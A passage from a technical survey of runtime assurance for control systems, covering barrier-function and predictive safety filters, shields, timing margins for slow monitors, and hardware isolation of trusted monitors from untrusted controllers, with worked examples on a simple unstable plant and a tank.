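This works only because h marks the edge of the recoverable region. If the engineers had used the safe limit of 2 instead, with h = 2 − x and α = 1, the filter would let x rise to 1.5 before it required the full push of −1. By then the push could no longer stop the drift, and x would pass 2 about 0.7 seconds later.

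The command must also affect h′ directly. When a car approaches a wall, braking changes its speed at once but its distance only later. If h is just the distance, u does not appear in h′ and the filter has nothing to adjust. Hobbs and colleagues use a function equivalent to h = 2d − v², where d is the distance, v is the speed and the maximum deceleration is 1. This function is positive as long as the car can still stop in time. At a speed of 1 with α = 1, the filter allows gentle acceleration at a distance of 2, and requires half braking at a distance of 1 and full braking at 0.5.

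### Early or late correction

α determines when the correction starts and how hard it is. If the untrusted controller of the example plant always proposes u = +1, the filter starts to intervene at x = (α − 1)/(α + 1), which is 0 for α = 1 and 0.8 for α = 9. The command then takes 2.3 seconds to go nine-tenths of the way from +1 to −1 with α = 1, and a quarter of a second with α = 9. A large α gives the untrusted controller more freedom, but the late, hard correction wears the actuator and leaves less room for errors in the model.

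Engineers at Bosch built a version with a similar setting for controllers that work in steps (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*). It requires the margin at the next step to be at least 1 − s times the current margin, where s is between 0 and 1. With s = 1, the filter only keeps the plant from crossing the edge. With s = 0.2, the margin can shrink by at most a fifth per step. If the example plant is at 0.9 and the filter acts every 0.1 seconds, the filter changes a proposed command of 1 to 0.05 with s = 1 and to −0.71 with s = 0.2.

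The Bosch method also makes h easier to find. It starts from any convex region in which some controller can keep the plant. It then sets h by how far out the state lies, with h equal to 1 at the centre, 0.5 halfway to the edge and 0 at the edge. For a chain of five inverted pendulums, which has ten state variables, computing a suitable region took about a second. A classical method for finding the largest possible region had not finished after 24 hours.

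If the untrusted controller keeps pushing outwards, the plant ends up at the edge whatever the value of α. The example plant approaches x = 1, where the filter needs the full push just to hold it and cannot also counter a disturbance. Engineers therefore move the edge inwards. If disturbances can add up to 0.1 to x′, they can use h = 0.9 − x and lower the limit on u by 0.1. At x = 0.9 the limit is then −1, just enough to hold the plant against the worst disturbance.

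A filter can guarantee its safety condition and still stall the plant at the edge, where it may do nothing useful. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, as well as endless oscillations and states that grow without bound.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter needs no function h. At each step it searches for a short plan of commands that begins as close as possible to the proposed command and ends in a region known to be safe. For a linear plant, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

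minimise ‖û − u₀‖², subject to

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ for each of N steps,

all states and commands within their limits, and

x_N in the terminal region.

Here û is the proposed command, u₀ is the first command of the plan, and A and B are the matrices that describe the plant. The filter sends only u₀ to the plant and makes a new plan at the next step. If it can't find one, it can fall back on the rest of the old plan. Black-Box Simplex also stores a backup plan, but it can only accept or reject the proposed command, while a predictive filter can adjust it. The terminal region can be much smaller than the full recoverable region because the plan steers the plant into it.

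Yin and colleagues tested such a filter on a simulated process with four connected tanks, adding random errors to a standard controller's commands. Without a filter, the plant was outside its limits in 41 percent of time steps at one error level and 49 percent at a higher one. It always stayed within them with the predictive filter, and also with a variant that learned the numbers in the optimisation problem by trial and error instead of deriving them from a model. The learned filter needed about 21,500 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 2.57 million for the original, but it changed the commands more. At the lower of these two error levels, the total squared change was 15.5, compared with 4.0 for the original.

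The model-based filter did worse at balancing a rod on a cart, a nonlinear plant for which it used a linear approximation. In one test the plant was outside its limits in 68 percent of steps with the filter and 23 percent without it. At the highest error level, the solver found no permissible command. The same failure occurred on a simpler plant whose model was exact, so the approximation can't be the only cause. Yin and colleagues blame the filter's short look-ahead, which can let the plant drift into states it can't get out of.

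The learned filter had no violations in any test, but its safety certificate covers only linear plants. The certificate also assumes that the optimisation runs until it converges, whereas the fast version stops after a small fixed number of iterations, such as ten.

A predictive filter can also keep the system a margin away from every limit to allow for errors in the filter's model. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) applies this to the continuous production of antibodies, with a second program that learns how large the margin should be. The method assumes, without proof, that the filter's changes leave the control loop stable.

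### Shields

Some rules concern the order of events rather than a quantity such as pressure. For example, a pump may start only after its outlet valve has opened. A shield is a filter that blocks any action that would break such a rule. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, next or eventually be true. Software then turns the rule into a small state machine that tracks events in the plant.

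The state machine in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* has three possible outputs: the rule will hold whatever happens next, it can no longer hold, or either is still possible. The method handles only rules whose violation can always be detected after a finite number of events, such as "the pump never runs against a closed valve". It can't handle a rule that the tank must eventually be full, because however long the tank stays empty, it could still fill later.

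In a physical plant, blocking only the last forbidden step may be too late, so a shield has to work backwards from the forbidden states to find all the earlier states from which the plant could no longer avoid them. Suppose a heating element must stay covered by liquid while it is hot, and it stays hot for two steps after someone switches it off. Emptying the tank takes three steps, can't be interrupted, and lowers the level by one unit per step. The liquid covers the element at level 1 and above.

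If the level is 2 and the heater is on, the shield must block emptying, because the level would reach 0 while the element was still hot. At level 3 it can allow emptying, provided the heater turns off at the same moment. An interlock that checked only whether the element was currently covered would allow emptying in both cases and leave the heater on.

The calculation needs a finite list of states, so engineers have to divide continuous quantities such as level into bands. Ten quantities with ten bands each give ten billion combinations. Shields therefore suit sequences and on-off equipment better than continuous quantities, for which barrier and predictive filters are more practical.

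### Filtering compared with switching

Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and barrier filtering on the same simulated vehicle, whose controller always commanded full acceleration towards an obstacle. Both methods let the vehicle use nearly the same range of positions and speeds, though the barrier filter was slightly more cautious. The switching design went straight from full acceleration to full braking, while the filter changed the command gradually.

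Jäger and colleagues, however, list chattering, or rapid fluctuation of the commands, as a weakness of filters, because small changes in the state near the edge can repeatedly turn the safety condition on and off. The size of the effect depends on α. In the example plant, a sensor error of 0.01 shifts the filter's limit by 0.02 when α = 1 and by 0.1 when α = 9. At the threshold of a simple switching design, the same error can flip the command from +1 to −1. The filter changes the command less abruptly than the switch as long as its output varies continuously with the state. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which it does.

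Engineers can also blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as the plant nears its limits. Pordal and colleagues do this for their drone, which stayed within its limits in three simulated scenarios. But blending two sensible commands can produce a bad one. If the untrusted controller proposes +1 and the fallback −1, an equal blend is zero, and the example plant drifts outwards. According to Jäger and colleagues, such cancellation makes blending hard to certify.

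*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that rely on a backup manoeuvre, with computing load as one of the measures. The backup barrier filter adjusts each command so that the manoeuvre stays available. The other two methods switch controllers. Model predictive shielding, which uses no logical rules despite its name, accepts a command only if the backup could safely take over one interval later. Gatekeeper looks for the longest time the untrusted controller could continue before the backup had to take over.

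In one simulation, a robot had to get through a corridor while a faster obstacle repeatedly swept along it, and the robot's backup was to hide in a side pocket. In the other, a car drove along a motorway, and its backup was to change lanes. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Scenario and method | Time the untrusted controller's commands went unchanged | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
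|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: backup barrier filter | 28.8% | No | 10.3 ms |
| Corridor: model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 ms |
| Corridor: gatekeeper, run in parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 1.3 ms |
| Motorway: backup barrier filter | 60.8% | Yes | 27.9 ms |
| Motorway: model predictive shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.6 ms |
| Motorway: gatekeeper, run in parallel | 100% | Yes | 3.0 ms |

The first measure puts the filter at a disadvantage because it counts a slight adjustment the same as a complete override. But the filter also failed to get the robot through the corridor, and it took roughly eight to eleven times as long to compute as model predictive shielding. Since model predictive shielding failed in the corridor too, Gatekeeper's look-ahead seems to have mattered more there than the choice between filtering and switching. Gatekeeper could predict that the robot would be able to reach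 safety later, even when it could not retreat immediately.

Filters can be fast if the problem is small enough to solve in advance. For an electric motor with two state variables, Wabersich and colleagues divided the possible inputs to the filter into 127 regions and stored a simple formula for each. The filter had to finish within the 150-microsecond control period, and it took 28.04 microseconds in the worst case.

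The stored formulas also make certification easier, because no optimisation has to run while the motor does. Most filters need a solver, which then becomes part of the trusted system. Jäger and colleagues note that the solver's running time is hard to bound if the plant responds nonlinearly to its commands. A switching design only has to check a condition and choose between two controllers. The first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, from the standards body ASTM, was based on switching, and Hobbs and colleagues report that its second edition allowed for other kinds of filter.

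The rod-balancing networks in the last section came to depend on the filter they were trained with. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* adds that either kind of intervention can turn several different unsafe proposals into the same corrected command, so the controller can't learn which proposals were worse. However, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce the best performance the controller can reach in the long run.

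The two designs also differ when no safe command exists. A switching design can always send the fallback's command, even if it comes too late to save the plant. A filter's optimisation has no solution, so engineers must decide beforehand what the actuator should do in that case. The optimisation can lack a solution even when the plant is still recoverable. Suppose the example plant has its edge at 0.9 and an unexpected disturbance has pushed x to 0.95. With α = 1 and no allowance for further disturbances, the filter requires u = −1, which brings the plant back. With α = 9 it requires −1.4, which the actuator can't deliver, although −1 would still have been enough.

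For linear plants with simple limits, Mousavi and colleagues provide tests that show in advance where such conflicts can arise and whether a different α would remove them. For the remaining cases, Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller that takes over whenever the filter finds no solution.

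## What happens when the trusted part is slower

A backup controller helps only if it takes over in time. A slow trusted part can compensate by acting earlier, but this leaves the untrusted controller less room to operate. If the delay is too long, the trusted part can't guarantee safety even by acting earlier.

### The largest safe checking interval

The example plant obeys x′ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, and a controller can recover it only while x is between −1 and 1. In the earlier calculations the untrusted controller held one command for the whole checking interval, so the monitor could judge that command alone. If the controller issues ten commands between checks, the monitor has to assume the worst about those it doesn't see, which is a full push outwards for the whole interval T. That push takes the plant from x to (x + 1)e^T − 1. The plant is still recoverable at the next check only if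 this is at most 1, so the monitor must take over unless

x ≤ 2e^(−T) − 1.

The threshold is 0.81 with T = 0.1 seconds and 0.21 with T = 0.5. Because the controller could push in either direction, it may run the plant only between −0.21 and 0.21 when T = 0.5. At T = ln 2, about 0.69 seconds, the only allowed state is the set point. With a longer interval, the monitor can't guarantee saving the plant from any state, however good its calculations are.

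Any delay between reading the sensor and moving the actuator adds to T. A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds but takes another 0.4 seconds for its decision to take effect has the same threshold, 0.21, as one that checks every 0.5 seconds and acts instantly.

Engineers can lengthen the permissible interval by weakening the untrusted controller. If that controller can use only a fraction m of the full push, while the fallback can use all of it, the longest permissible interval is ln(1 + 1/m) seconds. That is 1.1 seconds for half the push and 2.4 seconds for a tenth.

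The fallback controller may be slow as well. Suppose it applies u = −2x but updates its command only once every interval of length T. Near the set point, each interval multiplies x by 2 − e^T. At T = 0.5 the factor is 0.35, and the plant settles quickly. At T = 1.2 the factor is −1.3, so the plant overshoots the set point by more each interval, even though the same controller is stable when it updates continuously.

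### Setting a trip point

In a process plant, the threshold usually takes the form of a trip point, the reading at which the trusted part orders a shutdown. A simple rule is

trip point = limit − worst rate × (checking interval + sensing delay + valve time) − measurement error.

In a hypothetical tank, the level must not exceed 10 metres and can rise by at most 0.02 metres a second. The level signal arrives 1 second late, the inlet valve takes 10 seconds to close, and the reading may be wrong by 0.05 metres. If the monitor checks every 5 seconds, the level can rise for 16 seconds after the last reading below the trip point, or 0.32 metres, so the trip point is 9.63 metres. If it checks every 60 seconds, the level can rise for 71 seconds, or 1.42 metres, so the trip point is 8.53 metres and the operators have 1.1 metres less of the tank to use.

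Engineers can also start from the level they need and work out how often to check it. Filling the tank to 9 metres without a trip requires a check at least every 36.5 seconds. The rule treats the valve as fully open until it has finished closing. If the flow instead falls steadily over the 10 seconds the valve takes to close, the level rises only half as far in that time, and engineers who can rely on this could raise the trip point by 0.1 metres.

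The same margin works for plants with many variables. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin, 2014) requires every sampled state to be at least Mδ inside the limits, where M is the highest speed at which the state can change and δ is the sampling interval. The plant then can't leave the limits and return between two samples. The method subtracts a second margin for errors in the numerical prediction. A long interval needn't come from a slow computer. In one of the paper's examples, from clinical trials of automatic blood glucose control, the system could give insulin only every 30 minutes.

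Simplex designs often use this rule too. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common technique is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on the highest rate of change and the length of a time step, T, and to switch controllers outside the smaller region. The example plant has a highest speed of 2 inside the recoverable region, so its threshold is 1 − 2T. At T = 0.1 the threshold is 0.80, almost the same as the exact 0.81, but at T = 0.5 it is zero, while the exact threshold is 0.21. With a slow monitor, the rule therefore switches controllers much earlier than necessary.

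The margin can also be an amount of time. Phan and colleagues consider a rover that has a slow mission planner and a limited time to finish its task. They find every position the rover could reach within one update period of the planner, then compare the longest time it might need to finish from any of those positions with the time that will be left when the period ends.

### Safety filters that act at intervals

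A safety filter can also fail if it updates too slowly. A barrier function filter ensures that h′ ≥ −αh when it computes a command, but the actuator then holds that command until the next update. Suppose the example plant is at x = 0.9 and α = 20. The filter allows a full outward push, which would be harmless if the filter could correct it a moment later. If the actuator holds that push for 0.1 seconds, x reaches 1.10 and the plant is lost.

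The usual answer is to sample faster, which reduces the possible overshoot but does not eliminate it. *Power System CBFs* (2026), which covers filters for electricity networks, proves that the possible overshoot shrinks in proportion to how long the system holds a supervisory command. Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a car following another at a safe distance. When the car started exactly at the edge of the safe region, an ordinary filter let it cross the edge at every sampling rate they showed.

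A stricter condition can prevent the overshoot. The filter then requires

h′ ≥ −αh + ν,

where ν covers everything that could change before the next update. The question is how large ν must be. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, measure the cost in two ways. The controller margin is ν itself, the extra correction that the filter demands. The physical margin is the width of the strip inside the safe region where the filter may no longer let the plant move outwards.

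An earlier formula for ν assumes that the plant moves at its highest speed and that the condition deteriorates as fast as it can anywhere in the region. Breeden and colleagues derive a tighter formula, ν = ½Tη, where η is the fastest rate at which h′ can fall during the interval. They prove that this margin is at most half the margin given by an improved version of the earlier formula.

The difference is much larger on the example plant. With T = 0.1 and α = 10, the earlier formula gives ν = 2.31, and the filter stops all outward movement at x = 0.77. At x = 0.8 it requires a push of −1.11, which the actuator can't deliver, although the plant is easy to recover from there. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023), a later review, warns that a large enough controller margin can make a barrier function unusable in this way. The tighter formula gives ν = 0.11 and allows outward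 movement up to x = 0.99. In the simulations of Breeden and colleagues, the new conditions steered a vehicle around obstacles and turned a spacecraft in cases where the older method failed.

These methods work only when the command affects h′ directly, which rules out limits on quantities such as a car's distance from a wall. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) extends the approach to such limits with a correction that also grows with the sampling period. When several limits are tightened this way, there may be no command that satisfies them all. Liu and colleagues add an adjustable term to each condition to avoid this, and their simulated wheeled robot stayed safe where a conventional filter failed.

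Engineers would like to calculate how slowly a given filter may run. Bahati and colleagues prove that their modified controller is safe if the sampling interval is short enough, but they call the guaranteed interval conservative. The proof assumes that the plant moves away from its last measured state as fast as possible throughout the interval. It also depends on several constants that are difficult to find in practice. A plant may therefore be safe at a much longer interval than anyone can certify.

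Their alternative is to compute a new command only when the safety condition is about to fail. They prove that a minimum time always passes between two such events, so the controller never has to make infinitely many updates in a finite time. This saves computation, but the condition must still be checked continuously, so a slow trusted part can use the method only if it includes a fast, simple component to do the checking.

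### When commands or readings arrive late

Even a short delay can make a filter fail. In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) simulated a Segway, an unstable two-wheeled robot, that had to stay within half a metre of its starting point. An ordinary filter kept it there at 40 updates a second but failed at 20. It also failed when commands took effect 30 milliseconds late. A stricter filter that allowed for the sampling interval and errors in the estimated state kept the robot within its limit.

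If the delay is known, the trusted part can store the commands already on their way to the actuator, calculate where they will take the plant, and check the next command from that state instead of assuming the worst. Suppose commands reach the example plant's actuator 0.3 seconds late and the sensor reads 0.5. A monitor with no record of the pending commands must allow for x = 1.02 by the time it can act, so it should already have taken over. If its record shows that all the pending commands are zero, it predicts x = 0.67, and with T = 0.1 it can still allow a full push.

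The prediction is only as accurate as the model and the measurement. On this plant, a sensor error of 0.05 grows to 0.07 during the delay. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) points out that the delay must also be known accurately, because with a wrong estimate the filter corrects for the wrong state. The paper adds a margin to allow for prediction errors.

*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) describes a filter for linear plants whose delay is unknown. The filter predicts the plant's state after several more steps of the current command and checks that state against the limits. In a simulation with a one-step delay, the plant stayed within its position and speed limits when the filter predicted further ahead than the delay. Engineers using the filter need an upper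 bound on the delay, but not its exact value.

Checking more often doesn't make up for old sensor readings. In one simulation by Jäger and colleagues, the delivery robot's monitor made decisions 20 times a second, but satellite position fixes arrived only once a second. A noisy motion sensor covered the gaps, so most of the monitor's decisions relied on an estimated position.

### A usable answer within a fixed time

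Reachability analysis gives the monitor a more exact threshold, but a precise calculation may not finish before the deadline. The monitor can compute a rough answer first and refine it while time remains. The rough answer must contain every state the plant could reach, so that stopping early makes the monitor more cautious but never unsafe.

In the example plant, the monitor calculates how far x could rise in 0.5 seconds by dividing the interval into steps and using the highest speed x could reach in each one. With a single step, this is the worst-rate rule, and the threshold for taking over is zero. Two steps raise the threshold to 0.13, four to 0.17 and eight to 0.19. The exact value is 0.21.

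*WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* uses a single setting to fit the calculation to the deadline. The setting controls both the precision and the maximum number of times the main loop repeats. Looking only a short time ahead also shortens the calculation. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a self-driving car's monitor computes the states the car can reach over a short horizon and switches to a safety controller if they overlap with an obstacle or with the states another vehicle can reach.

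Adding steps makes the calculation more precise, but the plant keeps moving while it runs, so too many steps can make the result worse. If each step of the calculation for the example plant takes 10 milliseconds, four steps give the best threshold, 0.12. Eight steps give 0.10, no better than two, because the extra delay cancels the gain in precision.

The guarantee must assume the longest possible computing time, not the average. The slowest decision by Jäger and colleagues' monitor took almost 150 times as long as the average one, and they left the reason for later study. A calculation that runs past its deadline should count as a rejection, as it does in Black-Box Simplex.

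### Approval, override or limits

The effect of a slow trusted part depends on how engineers connect it to the controller. They can make every command wait for the trusted part's approval. They can let commands take effect at once while the trusted part samples the plant and overrides the controller when necessary. Or they can have the trusted part set limits for the next interval and use a simple, fast limiter to enforce them on each command.

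| Arrangement | Delay for each command | Exposure | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The full checking time | The plant changes while a command waits | Commands arrive too late, or not at all |
| Override | None | Any commands until an override takes effect | The override comes too late |
| Limits | Only that of the limiter | Any commands within the limits | The limits are out of date |

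Waiting for approval can destabilise a plant even if the trusted part never rejects a command. A controller that applies u = −2x holds the example plant steady when its commands act at once. If each command waits more than about 0.6 seconds for approval, the corrections arrive so late that the plant swings further each time. Approval therefore suits plants that stay as they are between commands, such as a tank with its valves closed. Commands that make the plant safer, such as shutting the tank's inlet valve, shouldn't have to wait for approval.

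Override doesn't change the controller's timing, but it requires the margins calculated above. A monitor crash can also go unnoticed, because the controller keeps running without being overridden, just as it would if everything were in order. Engineers therefore make the monitor send a regular signal, and they set the fallback controller to start when the signal stops.

Limits make better use of a slow part. Suppose it reads the example plant's state every 0.5 seconds and sets the strongest outward push that would still leave x at or below 1 after that time:

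u ≤ (1 − xe^T)/(e^T − 1).

At x = 0.5 the limit is 0.27, and the untrusted controller can send any command below that, at any rate. At x = 0.8 the limit is −0.49, so the limiter turns any weaker correction into a push of at least 0.49 back towards the set point. An override monitor with the same interval would take over at x = 0.21. With limits, the untrusted controller keeps running over the whole recoverable region, though the range of commands it can send narrows towards the edge.

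These limits are valid for only 0.5 seconds. At x = 0.5, a controller that uses the full 0.27 reaches the edge just as the next limits are due, and if they don't arrive, the plant becomes unrecoverable. Each set of limits therefore needs an expiry time, after which the limiter switches control to the fallback. The limiter is in the trusted part, but it only has to compare numbers and run a timer. Braking curves in train protection systems and caps on the total size of a batch of automated orders use a similar division of work.

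*Where to Put Safety?* (Beger, Chen and Hirche, 2026) analyses the related choice of whether to check the safety of a robot controlled over a network at the remote controller or in a local filter. The remote controller can plan ahead but receives old measurements. The local filter has fresh measurements but considers only the next step, so it may react late to an obstacle or get stuck in front of it. The paper proves that, for the same safety margin, the remote check tolerates smaller disturbances than the local filter, and that each additional step of delay reduces its tolerance further. By the paper's formula, with steps of 0.1 seconds and a delay of 0.5 seconds, a remote check on the example system tolerates at most about an eighth of the disturbance that a local filter can handle.

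One proposal combines a remote controller with a local filter. The remote controller accounts for safety when it plans but uses only part of the actuator's range, which leaves the local filter room to correct the remote controller's commands. Safety then depends only on the local filter, so the remote controller may relax its own safety conditions when it can't meet them all.

### A person as the slow part

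A human reviewer can be used in the same three arrangements, but the delays are minutes instead of fractions of a second. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute per command and the controller issues one every ten seconds. The queue grows by five commands a minute, so after ten minutes 50 commands are waiting and a new one will take 50 minutes to reach the plant. Five more reviewers would stop the queue from growing, but each command would still arrive a minute late. Human approval is practical only for rare decisions, such as starting a pump or changing a set point.

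The plant may also have changed by the time the reviewer approves a command. The level of the example tank can rise by 1.2 metres in one minute, so a command that was harmless when the controller proposed it may be dangerous when it takes effect. An approval should therefore lapse under set conditions, for instance after two minutes or if the level passes 8 metres. The PLC can check these conditions when it carries out the command.

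If a person watches a display and intervenes only when something looks wrong, the trip-point rule sets the alarm level. An operator who needs five minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and act must hear it at 3.73 metres, when the tank is little more than a third full. The alarm could be set higher if the operator were assumed to respond faster, but the operator would then have to respond that fast even at night and during other alarms. An automatic trip at 9.63 metres does not depend on the operator's response time.

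People are better suited to setting limits. An operator might decide once a shift how fast the tank may fill, and a PLC would then enforce that rate every second. If the operator caps the rise at 0.005 metres a second, a quarter of the original rate, an alarm at 8.4 metres leaves the same five minutes to respond, but the tank takes four times as long to fill.

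## Keeping the trusted part separate from untrusted software and hardware

The timing rules in the last section assume that the trusted monitor runs undisturbed, but it may share a processor, a power supply or a sensor with the untrusted controller. A controller that can overwrite the monitor's limits, use up its processor time or pass it false readings can defeat it, even if the monitor's code is correct.

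### Routes into the trusted part

Untrusted software can interfere with a monitor most directly through shared memory. Suppose the example tank's monitor keeps its trip point, 9.63 metres, in memory that the untrusted controller can also write to. A stray write could change the number to 96.3, and the monitor would then compare every reading correctly, but with a useless limit. *Trustworthy Embedded Computing for Cyber-Physical Control*, a Virginia Tech dissertation (Lerner, 2015), illustrates the weakness with a short function that copies text. In software, the function can overwrite neighbouring memory when the text is too long, but the same function built as a circuit has no neighbouring memory to overwrite.

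Untrusted programs can slow the monitor even when its memory is separate from theirs. In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun slowed a program more than 300-fold by running hostile programs on the other processor cores, even though the program had a core to itself. Dividing up the cache, the fast memory that the cores share, did not prevent this. The researchers identified a likely target, a buffer inside the cache that holds data on its way to main memory. Their later paper, *Cache Bank-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Multicore ARM Processors*, describes another such attack, in which an ordinary program floods one section of the cache with requests.

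A slowdown of that size would disable most monitors. With a check every 0.1 seconds, the monitor for the unstable example plant takes over at x = 0.81. If a check that normally takes 1 millisecond took 300 milliseconds, the threshold would have to be 0.34, and a monitor still set to 0.81 would act too late.

The operating system allocates memory and processor time, so a fault there can stop or alter any monitor that runs on it. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* that even a formally verified safety program is exposed to errors in the operating system, the supporting software and the processor. Their design therefore puts part of the protection in hardware. A few operating-system kernels have been formally verified, but Linux, which many complex controllers need, has more than 15 million lines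 of code.

An attacker can reach the monitor without going through the controller, either over a network connection or through the engineering workstation, the computer on which staff write and load the plant's control programs. In 2017, attackers used a workstation to reach a plant's shutdown system. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, infected Windows computers and intercepted the routines that read and write programs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), so engineers who looked at a PLC's program did not see the malware's changes.

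If the monitor and controller share a power supply, its failure can shut down both. Engineers can prepare for this with a fallback that needs no power, such as a spring-closed valve. But an untrusted chip might also disturb its neighbour electrically or infer secret data from it. In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), a study of chips from untrusted factories, Wahby, Howald and colleagues say that isolating two chips may therefore require separate power supplies.

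If the monitor gets its sensor readings through the untrusted controller, the controller can falsify them. The monitor therefore needs its own connection to the sensors.

Lerner turns these precautions into five requirements for a trusted component. Engineers must analyse all of its code and its implementation. It must have its own hardware for computing, memory and internal communication. It must exchange data with untrusted components only through hardware queues of limited size. Nothing may bypass or disable it, and it may offer only a fixed set of services. Changing its critical functions must require physical access or a provably secure procedure.

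### One computer divided by a hypervisor

A hypervisor is a small program that runs underneath the operating systems and divides one computer into virtual machines, each with its own share of the memory, processor cores and devices. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a hypervisor called CLARE to build two split designs, each on a single circuit board.

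The first balanced a pendulum upright at the end of a rotating arm. The untrusted controller, a neural network running under Linux, had three processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory. The trusted part had one core, 256 megabytes and a small real-time operating system. Only the trusted part could reach the angle sensors and the motor. It put each measurement in a mailbox for Linux and read the network's commands from a second one. Each mailbox held only the latest message, so Linux could not block the trusted part with a backlog.

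Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor tested whether the pendulum was inside a Lyapunov ellipsoid and whether Linux had sent a fresh command. In 10,000 samples, the ellipsoid calculation took at most 0.4 microseconds. The exchange with Linux, including the neural network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, just within the control period of 4 milliseconds. If a slower exchange had missed that deadline, the fallback controller would have taken over. The unpredictable timing of Linux could therefore reduce performance without endangering the pendulum.

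Nesti and colleagues' monitor tested only the pendulum's present state, although they acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next one. They left out the prediction because they were short of computing time, and their ellipsoid was so conservative that the omission never caused a failure in the experiments.

The second machine was a rover that drove itself along a corridor. The trusted part controlled the motors and received distances from a lidar, a laser rangefinder. The untrusted part had the camera and the internet connection. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and then stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. More than 99 percent of test messages made the round trip between the two parts in 10 microseconds or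 less, so the separation added almost no delay.

The researchers also simulated an attack by doubling the neural network's speed commands. The monitor slowed the rover in the bends, and the rover completed the course. The test covered the speed limits but not the separation, because nobody tried to break out of the untrusted virtual machine.

The rover's design has two weaknesses. First, its trusted part also ran Linux, which provided the lidar drivers, and a robotics framework that sometimes behaved unexpectedly, so the safety claim depended on millions of lines of unverified code. Second, the researchers set short safety distances at the sides, because longer ones would have stopped the rover constantly in a corridor 2 metres wide. They considered this acceptable because the neural network never commanded more than 1 metre a second. That made safety depend on the untrusted controller, and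 their simulated attack removed that speed limit.

Lerner calls it dangerous to depend on hypervisors for isolation, because the trusted and untrusted sides still share processors, memory and internal connections. Bechtel and Yun's attacks exploit this kind of sharing to cause slowdowns. CLARE reserves memory bandwidth for each side and divides the cache, which should limit such slowdowns, but Nesti and colleagues did not test it against a hostile program.

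### Two computers

Running the trusted part on a separate computer gives it its own processor and memory. *A Simplex Architecture for Intelligent and Safe Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vivekanandan, Garcia and colleagues) describes a 2016 drone prototype built this way. The untrusted controller ran under Linux on an Nvidia Tegra board with four cores at 2.3 gigahertz. The monitor and fallback controller ran on an Arduino, a simple hobbyist board with one core at 80 megahertz and no operating system.

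The researchers chose the slow board, an Arduino, for its reliability. Cosmic radiation can flip bits in a chip's memory, and they expected fewer such errors in a chip with a lower clock speed and fewer, less densely packed transistors. The Arduino had its own motion sensor and satellite receiver, while the Tegra had the camera and radar.

The fallback took over if the Tegra crashed, lost its connection, answered late or sent something that wasn't a number. The Arduino then restarted the Tegra. In a test with the real electronics and a simulated aircraft, the drone kept flying after the researchers shut down the main controller in mid-flight. The separate board protected the monitor, but the monitor had no definition of an unsafe state or a recoverable region, so it would have accepted a valid, punctual command to dive into the ground. Vivekanandan and colleagues left unsafe states, sensor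 faults and intrusions to future work.

A second board also adds weight, takes up space and uses power. Nesti and colleagues give this as a reason for putting both parts on one board.

### A monitor in configurable hardware

A monitor can also share a chip with the controller without sharing its processor. Some chips combine ordinary processor cores with configurable logic, circuits that engineers can define after the chip is made. Lerner, working with Cameron Patterson and others at Virginia Tech, put the monitor and the fallback controller in this logic. All communication between the production controller and the sensors, actuators and network passes through these circuits, which the controller's software cannot change.

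The engineers write the monitor in the programming language C and a tool translates it into a circuit, so they can use existing proof software for C. For one monitor, a theorem prover took a few minutes to confirm that the fallback's command always goes out when any checked value is outside its limits.

Lerner tested the design on a robot that carries hazardous cargo between two stations, this time with the controller and the trusted part on separate chips. The monitor's rules depended on the stage of the job. For example, it blocked any command to open the arms while the robot was holding its load. If an essential command, such as an order to stop, did not arrive in time, the monitor started the fallback, which returned the cargo to where it came from. The monitor blocked every malicious command the researchers injected. Its circuit added at most seven clock cycles, or about 47 billionths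 of a second, to each command.

Such a monitor can't be reprogrammed over the network, so an infected workstation can't alter its program. But staff have to visit the controller whenever the plant's limits change. A later version of the design accepts authenticated changes to certain limits over the network if the new values stay within a fixed range.

### Running a copy of the controller ahead of time

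Configurable logic also has room for a processor that runs a copy of the untrusted controller faster than real time. In Lerner's example, the production controller sent a motor one command every millisecond. The copy controlled a mathematical model of the motor and needed 1.43 microseconds per step, so it could run more than 500 steps ahead within each millisecond. Lerner ran it 200 steps ahead, which is 200 milliseconds of motor operation.

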